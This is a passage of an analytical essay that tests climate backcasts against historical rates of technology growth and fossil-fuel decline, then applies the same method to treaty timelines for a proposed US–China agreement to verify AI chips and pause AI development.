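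McLaren and Markusson (2020), in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, argue that carbon removal was only the latest in a series of technological promises. They divide climate policy into five phases, each with its own way of stating the goal and its own technologies for meeting it.

| Phase | How people stated the goal | Technologies they expected to help |
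|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | A stable climate | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts in emissions | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture at power stations |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A concentration of carbon dioxide in the air | Carbon capture at power stations, with BECCS emerging |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | A carbon budget | BECCS |
| Paris, 2015 | A temperature | BECCS, other removal methods |

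By their account, scientists in each phase first promised that a new technology would make the target cheaper to meet. Then governments delayed, emissions kept rising, and modellers could no longer meet the target without the technology. Scientists first presented carbon capture, for example, as a slower and cheaper way to move away from coal. Few companies built it, but some built new coal plants on the promise that they would be "CCS-ready". McLaren and Markusson call the result "prevarication", though they accept that scientists made the promises in good faith. They saw no natural end to the series and expected modellers to turn next to reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

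The history fits the argument, but it is hard to show that the promises caused the delay. Governments that put off closing coal plants had many reasons, including electricity prices and miners' votes, and might have done just as little if the models had never included BECCS. Anderson and Peters complained that removal was almost completely absent from policy discussions, and that many policymakers did not realise how much of it the models assumed. Policymakers who had never heard of the technology could not take comfort from it, but they could still take comfort from the headline that 2°C remained possible. Geden believed that they did, and that they ignored the conditions attached to it.

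### The modellers' reply

Modellers can answer that governments asked them a conditional question. The Paris conference invited the IPCC to report on 1.5°C, and the panel described what meeting that limit would take. If it would take an implausible amount of carbon dioxide removal, readers learned something useful about the target. The IPCC also declined a request to judge whether 2°C was an adequate goal compared with 1.5°C, saying that the choice depends on values.

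Modellers were open about the problem. Vuuren, Deetman and colleagues (2013), in *The role of negative CO2 emissions for reaching 2 °C*, stressed how uncertain BECCS was and asked for early studies of how much would be available. Fuss and colleagues, several of whom work with such models, noted that pathways without removal were all substantially more expensive, and wanted researchers to find out quickly whether removal could work. A reply to Anderson and Peters, reproduced in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to "The trouble with negative emissions"*, warned that their language could sideline potentially important options.

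Models can also fail to find a pathway that meets the target. In the modelling behind the 2018 report, no model reached 1.5°C in a world of hostile, inward-looking countries with rapid population growth. This is some evidence that modellers could not have produced a pathway to just any goal. But a failed attempt produces no pathway to publish, so databases of pathways include only the successful ones.

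The reply is sound, but it doesn't address whether the conditions are realistic. Sognnaes and colleagues found that, for the same near-term cuts, their models produced much more carbon capture when they used a single carbon price for the whole economy than when they represented governments' actual policies. Those policies are a mixture of subsidies, standards and taxes that differ between countries and industries. The usual backcast, which assumes a single carbon price, therefore overstates how much carbon capture would follow from present policies, even if the engineering works.

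Peng, Iyer and colleagues make a related criticism from inside the field in *Climate policy models need to get real about people*. They want modellers to include how voters, companies and politicians respond to climate policy. In *Navigating the political* (2022), van Beek, Oomen and colleagues, including the leading modeller Detlef van Vuuren, studied how modellers and policymakers adjusted to each other over the 1.5°C goal, which they call "political calibration". They doubt that the models are politically neutral.

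Another remedy is to publish a forward projection beside the backcast. Sognnaes and colleagues ran seven models forward from existing policies and pledges and found warming of 2.2°C to 2.9°C by 2100. The results depended more on which model they used than on how hard they assumed governments would try, which is a reason to be wary of any single model, whether it runs forward from current policies or backward from a target. *A review of criticisms of integrated assessment models* (2019) concludes that the models remain critically important because they can handle many technologies and policies consistently, but that analysts should increasingly use other methods alongside them.

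### The International Energy Agency's roadmap

The climate backcast best known to general readers is *Net Zero by 2050*, published in May 2021 by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The report starts from a world energy system with net-zero emissions in 2050 and works back to more than 400 milestones. Several of the most prominent milestones are now due or nearly due.

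| Year | Milestone | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No approvals for new coal plants without carbon capture, or for new oil and gas fields | Governments have continued to approve both |
| 2025 | No sales of new fossil-fuel boilers | Sales continue |
| 2030 | 60% of new cars are electric | About 25% |
| 2035 | No sales of new petrol or diesel cars | Not yet due |
| 2040 | Net-zero emissions from electricity worldwide | Not yet due |

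The figure for electric cars is a forecast for 2026 from the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026). The share of electric cars would have to grow by about 24% a year to reach 60% by 2030.

The roadmap's dated milestones were much easier to check than a temperature in 2100, and they also showed where it was weak. The agency could estimate how many electric cars factories might build, but it did not explain what would make governments everywhere stop approving profitable projects at once, as the first milestone required.

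In the original pathway, nearly half of the emission cuts in 2050 came from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations in 2021. In the agency's 2023 update, that share had fallen to about 35%, and solar installations and electric car sales were keeping pace with the original milestones. This suggests that a backcast need not rely more heavily on speculative technology as its deadline approaches. The update also included a case in which governments delayed action until 2030, which would require removing nearly 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere each year in the second half of the century.

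The peak temperature rose instead. The 2021 roadmap had an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C without overshoot, and in the 2023 update warming peaked just below 1.6°C. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article on the agency's latest annual outlook, reports a peak of 1.7°C and an overshoot lasting decades. Each edition starts from the energy system as it then is, so delay means either faster cuts later or more warming. Showing more warming is more honest than assuming faster cuts, but someone who reads only that the world can still return to 1.5°C by 2100 could easily miss the change.

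### Emissions against the pathways

When Anderson and Peters published their article in 2016, Anderson said that meeting 1.5°C without carbon removal would require the world economy to stop emitting carbon within a decade, according to the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*. That decade has passed, and emissions are higher than in 2016. The World Meteorological Organization found that 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times, at about 1.55°C. The Paris limit refers to an average over decades, so that one year did not breach it.

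In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that a breach is now unavoidable. Its annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' plans with the cuts the Paris goals require. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) puts total greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. Emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015. The IEA thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but a peak falls far short of the decline that every pathway requires.

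UNEP's lowest remaining pathway peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to be 18% below their 2025 level in 2030, 45% below in 2035 and 69% below in 2040. This requires cuts of about 4% a year at first, 8% a year in the early 2030s and 11% a year in the late 2030s. All three rates are above the 3% that advisers once considered the limit. If countries carried out their plans in full, emissions would fall by only 5% to 8% by 2030 and 11% to 15% by 2035.

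UNEP also changed how it measures the gap. Its summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the difference between pledges and the new pathway at 16 billion tonnes in 2035. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the previous year's pathway, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020. Most of the apparent improvement comes from starting the pathway later and allowing more warming. McLaren and Markusson might see this as another reframing of the target. But UNEP published both figures and said that the world could no longer meet the original goal, so it was more open than Geden, in 2015, expected climate advisers to be.

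Estimates of future warming range from at least 2.4°C in the IEA's outlook to 2.8°C under current policies in UNEP's report. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that countries' plans would lead to about 2.6°C, and that every five years of emissions at the present level adds around 0.1°C to peak warming. A plan that misses 1.5°C can still be very valuable, because a peak of 1.8°C would do less damage than one of 2.6°C.

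### Net-zero laws and cheap solar power

The 1.5°C target changed what governments promised. In 2018, the IPCC worked backward from that target and found that carbon dioxide emissions had to reach net zero around 2050. This gave governments a deadline for their own emissions that they could put into law, which they couldn't do with a global temperature. The British government asked for new advice after the IPCC's report, and in 2019 Parliament raised the country's legal target for 2050 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. The European Union made net zero by 2050 binding in 2021. By then, according to Peng and colleagues, about two-thirds of the world's carbon emissions came from countries that had committed to net zero by mid-century.

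Politicians who will have retired by 2050 can easily commit to a target for that year, and UNEP's figures show how far the plans for 2035 fall short. The 2050 date also no longer fits the reasoning that produced it, because every year of delay should bring the net-zero deadline forward, but most countries have kept 2050. Still, UNEP finds evidence that climate policies do reduce emissions. So many governments probably would not have chosen the same goal without a common backcast, though nobody can say how much less they would have done.

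Solar power is the best evidence that the pathways were not uniformly optimistic. UNEP reports that since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have continuously outpaced the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than predicted ten years ago. If modellers had simply been adjusting assumptions to make the target look reachable, cheap solar panels would have been an obvious place to start. They relied heavily on carbon removal, which hardly anyone had built, and were too cautious about solar panels that companies were already mass-producing. This caution probably increased the reliance on removal, because when clean electricity is expensive in a model, more of the reductions have to come from elsewhere.

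However, the surprise has not been large enough to keep the 1.5°C pathways feasible. The Energy Transitions Commission calculates that clean electricity met only about 40% of the growth in the world's energy demand in 2025. Until clean electricity meets all of that growth, fossil fuel use can keep rising even if solar and wind expand at record speed.

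## Testing pathways against historical rates of change

Almost every pathway to 1.5°C needs something to change faster than it is changing now, and so do most plans for controlling advanced AI. Researchers can test such a pathway against history by working out the speed it requires, finding comparable past cases, adjusting for size, and checking whether any moved as fast. If none did, the pathway may still be possible, but its planners have to explain what will be different this time.

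The adjustment for size prevents misleading comparisons. Denmark gave up coal power very quickly after 2007, but it uses less than 50 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, while Asia uses about 12,000. A few large wind farms make a big difference in Denmark, but Asia would need thousands, spread across dozens of countries with their own governments.

### Feasible for whom?

*The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) defines feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". In its example, Anna might cross a lake. It is plausible that she will cross if she gets a boat and learns to sail. Crossing is feasible if she already has a boat and is learning to sail, and probable if she can sail it and needs something from the other side.

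Analysts can judge a plan's feasibility from the inside, by listing the barriers and asking how people could overcome them, or from the outside, by looking at similar past plans. A "feasibility space" combines the two. Researchers plot past cases on a chart by how fast things changed and under what conditions, then plot the pathway on the same chart to see which cases, if any, are nearby.

In an earlier paper, *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), Jewell and Cherp also asked for whom an action is feasible. The answer depends on whom the analysts are advising. One study they cite estimated that American businesses and households would block a carbon price above roughly a hundredth of the damage the carbon does. The study treated that resistance as a constraint but assumed politicians were free to choose among policies, because it was written for politicians.

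By this rule, the AI Futures Project can leave an American president's choice open in *AI 2040*, because American policymakers are its audience, but it can't leave open how China, Congress or the AI companies would react.

### How fast technologies grow

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, fitted such curves to eight technologies, including oil refineries, nuclear power, jet aircraft, cars and low-energy light bulbs. The formula is *y* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *K* is the final level, *b* is the steepness and *t*₀ is the time of fastest growth. Growing from 10% to 90% of *K* takes (ln 81) ÷ *b* years. To adjust for size, they divided *K* by the world's total energy use at *t*₀.

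Technologies that ended up larger took longer to grow, and the relationship was surprisingly regular. On the fitted line, each extra decade of growth corresponds to a final size about 4.5 times as large. Wilson and colleagues applied the same method to eight scenarios from a model that the IPCC often uses. Technologies mostly grew more slowly in the scenarios than they had historically. Nuclear power had taken 19 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level worldwide, but in the scenarios it took more than 85.

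One possible reason is that modellers limit how fast any technology can grow. Without a limit, a model may switch the whole world to a new kind of power station as soon as that kind becomes slightly cheaper. A limit that is sensible over a decade may be too strict over a century. But Wilson and colleagues had only eight historical cases, and the gap shrank when they compared power stations only with other power stations. Their method also leaves out technologies that are still growing exponentially, as solar power was.

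Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured how much wind and solar output grew each year as a share of a country's total electricity supply, and looked for when growth stopped accelerating. The study covered the 60 largest electricity markets, according to *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' own explanation of their results, published by the Breakthrough Institute.

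| Growth per year, as a share of electricity supply | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Typical national peak | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Among the fastest large countries | 1.5% (Britain) | 1.1% (Japan) |
| Among the fastest of all countries | 2.6% (Ireland) | 1.8% (Chile) |
| Needed worldwide in half of 1.5°C scenarios | More than 1.3% | More than 1.4% |

A quarter of the scenarios needed solar to grow by more than 3.3% a year worldwide. The researchers also found that solar did not grow faster in countries that started later and could learn from the pioneers. Cheaper equipment helped these countries, but whatever had delayed them, such as weak institutions, seemed to keep slowing them down.

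Solar power has since grown much faster. The research group Ember put the worldwide increase in 2024 at 474 terawatt-hours, or about 1.5% of all electricity. That was faster than the rate for Japan and slightly above the rate half the scenarios needed. Within about three years, global growth had shown that the figures from Cherp and colleagues were not an upper limit, though they had said only that matching the fastest countries worldwide "may be challenging".

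### How fast fossil fuels decline

People can build solar panels without closing any coal plants, so testing a pathway also means checking how fast it cuts fossil fuel power. Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, looked for ten-year periods between 1960 and 2018 in which a country or region generated less electricity from coal, oil or gas. They divided the fall by total electricity supply. If total supply is 300 units and coal power falls from 120 to 30, the decline is 30%.

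They found 147 cases of decline by more than 5%, counting recent pledges to phase out coal. Almost all of the fastest declines were in small countries.

| Size of electricity system | Fastest declines over ten years |
|---|---|
| Under 50 terawatt-hours a year | More than 30%, in ten cases |
| 100 to 1,000 | 30% for British coal, 2007–17, with almost all others below 25% |
| Single countries over 1,000 | 19% for American coal, 2008–18 |
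| The OECD group of mostly rich countries, nearly 10,000 | 11% for coal, 2008–18 |
| The world | 5% for oil, 1977–87 |

The researchers built a feasibility space by plotting the decline in each of the 43 cases in systems larger than 100 terawatt-hours against the change in electricity demand. A fuel is easier to give up when demand is falling, because a country doesn't have to replace all of it. They divided the chart into four zones. Zone A has many precedents. Zone B has a few, none in systems above 600 terawatt-hours, and in nearly all of the zone's cases the country switched to another fossil fuel or to nuclear power. Zone C has none. The only cases in zone D are former Soviet countries whose economies collapsed in the 1990s.

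Coal in Asia does badly on this test. In the 1.5°C pathways with little or no overshoot, it typically falls by 31% between 2020 and 2030, while electricity demand grows by 27%. The nearest precedent of similar size is the 11% fall in the OECD, where demand grew by only 1%. The OECD's coal plants were also older, averaging 31 years when the decline began, compared with 12 years for Asia's in 2020. Of the 35 pathways, 23 are in zone C and six are in zone B. The other six are in zone A for that decade, but they assume that every country introduced a carbon tax in 2020.

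Vinichenko and colleagues leave open the possibility of the faster declines, since new technologies and policies may appear. The comparison shows where the future would have to differ most from the past and what has caused rapid declines before. Most of the countries in zone B feared losing their energy supply, particularly after the oil crises of the 1970s, and those in zone D had suffered a disaster.

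### Three tests for carbon capture

Carbon capture is harder to test because so little of it exists. At the time of Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell's 2024 study, companies could capture about 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The study, *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, used a different historical comparison for each stage of growth.

| Period | What they tested | Comparison |
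|---|---|---|
| Until 2030 | How many planned plants companies finish | Past carbon capture plans, of which 88% failed, and early American nuclear plans, of which 45% failed |
| 2030–2040 | How fast capacity accelerates | Nuclear, wind and solar power at a similar stage |
| After 2040 | The largest amount added in a year, relative to the market | The peak growth of nuclear, wind and solar power |

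If plans fail as often as before, capacity will reach only 0.07 billion tonnes a year in 2030. In the most optimistic feasible case, planned capacity doubles to about 0.6 billion tonnes and only 45% of it fails. The remaining 55%, plus 0.04 billion tonnes from existing plants, gives 0.37 billion tonnes, less than half of the 0.9 billion that the median 1.5°C pathway needs.

Only 10% of the pathways to 1.5°C or 2°C pass all three tests, and nearly all of those store less than 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. Some of the pathways that fail at least one test store 1,400 billion tonnes. The limit would rise to about 1,100 billion tonnes if no carbon capture plans failed and capture grew as fast as the equipment that removes sulphur from power station smoke once did.

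Only one of the pathways that meet 1.5°C with little or no overshoot passes the test, a low-energy pathway that uses no carbon capture. But Jewell and Cherp note that it may be infeasible for other reasons, such as barriers to adopting efficient equipment everywhere at once.

### How long treaties take

Planners can test a treaty in a similar way by measuring how long past agreements took to get from the start of serious talks to the first working checks. The table lists five well-known agreements, including START I and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons.

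| Agreement | Talks begin | Signed | In force | Checks begin | Years from talks to checks | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 1972 | 7 | Still in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 | 17 | Still in force |
| START I | 1982 | 1991 | 1994 | 1995 | 13 | Expired in 2009 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 1989 | 2.6 | Still in force |
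| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2011 | 1.9 | Expired in 2026 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and counting from then would double the first figure to 14 years.

The two fastest agreements had the advantage of not having to create an inspection system from scratch. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relies on countries to report their own production and has no routine inspections. In 2018, scientists discovered from air samples that someone was still making a banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. New START replaced START I, under which American and Russian inspectors had visited each other's bases for almost 15 years. Their governments took 13 years to get the first system working and less than two to agree on its successor.

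The five treaties began slowly, but all of them remained in force for longer than the 11 years Plan A would have to survive, from 2029 to 2040. New START's inspections, however, lasted only nine years. The two countries stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended the treaty in 2023.

Laws on AI have been slow too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire, were due to start applying in August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. That is 6.6 years after the proposal, or 7.3 years for AI in those products. The EU also already had courts, regulators and a working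 legislature, whereas the United States and China have no such shared institutions.

### The slack in Plan A

Friedman objects that Plan A moves from "immature prototypes" to inspections, near-complete accounting of AI chips and worldwide enforcement in about three years. He notes that the group's own assessment lists much of the core verification work as not started or not on track.

The political part is even faster. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business executives, that the president makes the offer in 2029, and by the end of that year each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Within another year, every company with the equivalent of more than about 2,800 H100 chips, worth roughly $18 million, has accounted for its chips, and most of the world has joined.

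The deadline comes from the AI Futures Project's assumption that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. If the accounting must be finished by the end of 2029, governments have three years from now, or one year if they wait for the next president. Subtracting the historical durations from the time available gives the spare time.

| If checks take as long as for | Years needed | Slack if talks start now | Slack if talks start in January 2029 |
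|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 1.9 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| Montreal Protocol | 2.6 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| EU AI Act's first high-risk duties | 6.6 | −3.6 | −5.6 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 7 | −4 | −6 |
| START I | 13 | −10 | −12 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17 | −14 | −16 |

Even the fastest of these precedents would be almost a year late on the scenario's own schedule. If talks began today, only the two with special advantages would be on time.

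The table favours Plan A in one way, because a first inspection is much less than near-complete accounting. New START allowed 18 inspections a year in each country, at a few dozen declared bases. Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty had worked in Iraq for years before the 1991 Gulf War, but they uncovered the country's secret nuclear weapons programme only after the war.

In another way, the table is too harsh, because Plan A's countries pause training during the accounting and so don't have to finish it before the danger starts to grow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres, so the two governments could start with a crude pause like the one Kokotajlo suggested. But if the accounting took as long as New START, the pause would last nearly two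 years, whereas in the scenario, research restarts in 2030, the year after the deal.

The equipment has a separate schedule. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of one to two years leaves up to a year of slack before January 2029, if governments or donors start paying for the work now. But IFP, an American think tank, is still recommending the construction of prototypes, test sites and a first fully verifiable data centre, so these devices are at the stage where Kazlou and colleagues counted failed plans instead of measuring growth. If five independent projects each had the 88% failure rate of carbon capture, there would be a 47% chance that at least one succeeded. At the 45% failure rate of early nuclear plans, the chance would be 98%. Neither industry is much like AI verification, but the difference shows why a schedule that relied on one device project would be fragile.

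### Which past cases count

A supporter of Plan A could object that most of these negotiators were in no hurry. The dates show how fast governments chose to move, and frightened governments might move much faster. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people turn to whatever plan is ready.

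There is precedent for this. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than ten months to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. They reached a deal quickly partly because they dropped the underground ban and its inspections, which is the part that resembles Plan A.

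Inspectors have also arrived quickly. In April 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its nuclear sites, and inspectors were there about six weeks later. In September 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb Syria for using chemical weapons, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove the weapons, and inspectors arrived within three weeks. By the following summer Syria had given up all the chemicals it had declared, but its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

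In both cases, powerful countries imposed inspections on a much weaker one, which could not demand to inspect them in return. Both efforts also used inspectors and rules that already existed. China is too strong for other countries to impose inspections on it, and no comparable organisation inspects AI chips. Inspectors in China would also have to find nearly everything themselves, which the inspectors in Syria did not have to do.

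Crash programmes are a better comparison for the equipment. The United States built the atomic bomb in about three years, and Operation Warp Speed helped deliver a COVID-19 vaccine within seven months of its launch. But in each case one government could pay for the work and give the orders. Friedman argues that a state's ability to act depends on the task. China, for instance, is good at building infrastructure and directing companies but much less suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure. A crash programme could therefore produce the devices on time without making either country more willing to install them.

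Another weakness of the list is that it includes only agreements that ended with working checks. Adding agreements that didn't counts against Plan A. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without inspections. Talks to add them began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001. Countries began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1994 and signed it in 1996, but it has never entered into force, so nobody can carry out the inspections it provides for. The median time for the five successful agreements is 7 years. Adding these two, each at more than 30 years and counting, raises the median to 13.

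Seven treaties are far too few for a precise estimate, and the record for solar power shows how quickly a precedent can become outdated. Still, across both the failures and the successes, rival countries of similar strength have set up inspections quickly only when they already had a system to build on.

### Does faster AI mean faster governments?

AI itself might speed up some steps. It could search customer records for missing chips, help engineers design monitoring devices, or check a draft treaty for loopholes overnight. It would help less with steps that depend on people's consent or on physical work, such as a Senate vote or installing devices in thousands of buildings.

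New START gives a rough idea of how quickly a treaty can be negotiated and put into effect. Negotiators took 11 months to reach a signed treaty, the two governments took another 10 to ratify it, and inspections began two months later. If AI had made the negotiations ten times as fast, the total would have fallen from 23 months to about 13, which is still longer than the year in Plan A. Skipping ratification would save nearly as much time, but the next president could then abandon the deal more easily.

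Meanwhile, the deadline may move closer. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours of skilled human work to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks, and 84-fold in the 23 months that New START took. The trend may not continue, and longer software tasks don't translate directly into superintelligence, but a negotiator who needed an extra year would be dealing with very different AI by the end of it.

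Rapid progress in AI has not yet made lawmaking faster in Europe. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, EU legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI to a bill they were already negotiating. They later postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

A frightening advance in AI could still change what leaders are willing to sign, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends having measures ready for that moment. The nuclear test ban treaty is a precedent for such preparation. It has never entered into force, but its members have built a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations, which has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced. Governments could similarly train inspectors and try out their equipment in a few willing data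 centres in 2027, well before any agreement between Washington and Beijing.
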